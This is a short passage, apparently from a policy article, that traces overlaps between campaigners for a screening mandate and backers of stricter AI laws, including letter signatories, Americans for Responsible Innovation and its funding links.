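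Many of the people who campaign for screening also want stricter AI laws. Andrew Weber and Lawrence Lessig signed the letter after supporting SB 1047, and Amodei signed it while his company was backing Illinois's audit law. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for a screening mandate and published a brief on it in January (ARI, 2026). In June, it ran advertisements urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, also co-founded Public First, which received Anthropic's $40 million.
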